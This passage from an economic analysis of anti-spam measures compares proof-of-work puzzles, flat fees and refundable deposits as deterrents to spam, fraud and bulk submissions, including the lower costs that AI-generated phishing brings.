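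Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They assumed that a spammer needed to earn about $2 a day from each computer to cover costs and make a living, and could charge as much as a tenth of a cent per email, so 2,000 emails a day would be enough. To keep a computer below that number, each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds. The average computer sent about 60 ordinary emails a day, which would require 43 minutes of computing, or nearly three hours on a slow machine.

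Spammers who hijack computers don't have to pay for them. Laurie and Clayton estimated that if spammers controlled a million machines, keeping spam to 1% of legitimate mail volume would require each email to carry a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve. At that difficulty, sending 60 ordinary emails would take almost six hours. Many people send far more email than average, and data from a large British internet provider showed that puzzles this hard would stop significant numbers of legitimate senders from sending their usual volume.

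Some spammers earn much less than a tenth of a cent per email. The pharmacy campaign that Kanich and colleagues later measured brought in less than a thousandth of a cent per email. At that rate, a puzzle that takes about a third of a second would make spamming unprofitable on a computer that costs $2 a day. But that campaign was sent through a botnet, so its operators didn't have to buy the computers.

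One way to spare honest senders is to require proof of work for only some messages. In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, Gardner-Stephen proposed requiring it only for mail that a filter considers likely to be spam. An honest sender whose message was wrongly flagged would then lose some computing time instead of the message. Another proposal required the work only for the first contact between two people. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, a mailing list reply, accepted that such approaches might change the calculations but said they added a lot of complexity.

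AI makes proof-of-work less useful against targeted fraud. The personalized phishing emails that Czybik and colleagues tested cost about 3 cents each to produce. At $2 a day for a computer, a 43-second puzzle would add only a tenth of a cent. Other requirements that take effort, such as answering questions or recording a video, also become less effective if AI can do the work. A fee stays the same however easily AI can produce an entry.

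A flat fee mostly affects people who submit in bulk. At $1 per job application, someone who sends 1,000 unsuitable applications pays $1,000, while someone who applies for 20 suitable jobs pays $20. But even $20 may be too much for someone who is out of work. A fee also doesn't stop a cheat who expects to gain more than the fee from a single application.

A refundable deposit costs cheats more than honest people, provided the enforcer can usually tell them apart afterward. Suppose everyone deposits 50 and loses it if the enforcer judges their entry to be spam. If 2% of honest participants and 80% of spammers lose their deposits, the deposit costs an honest participant 1 on average and a spammer 40. This restores the difference in costs that Spence's signaling model requires, even if AI has made writing equally easy for everyone.

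Deposits also make accounts less disposable. In the checking example, a deposit of 800 would raise the cost of being caught from 100 to 900, so checking one case in ten would again be enough. Laurie and Clayton mention one such scheme, Bonded Sender, as a possible help with mailing lists. Senders posted money that they could lose if recipients complained. The enforcer shouldn't keep the deposits it confiscates, because it would then profit from false positives.

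The main drawback is that honest people without 800 to spare can't take part, even though they would get it back. Waiving the deposit for people with a good record doesn't help newcomers, who have no record yet. The enforcer could ask for 200 instead, but being caught would then cost 300, and the enforcer would have to check one case in four. Cheaper AI checks could make that affordable, but only if they remain accurate when participants use AI to get past them.
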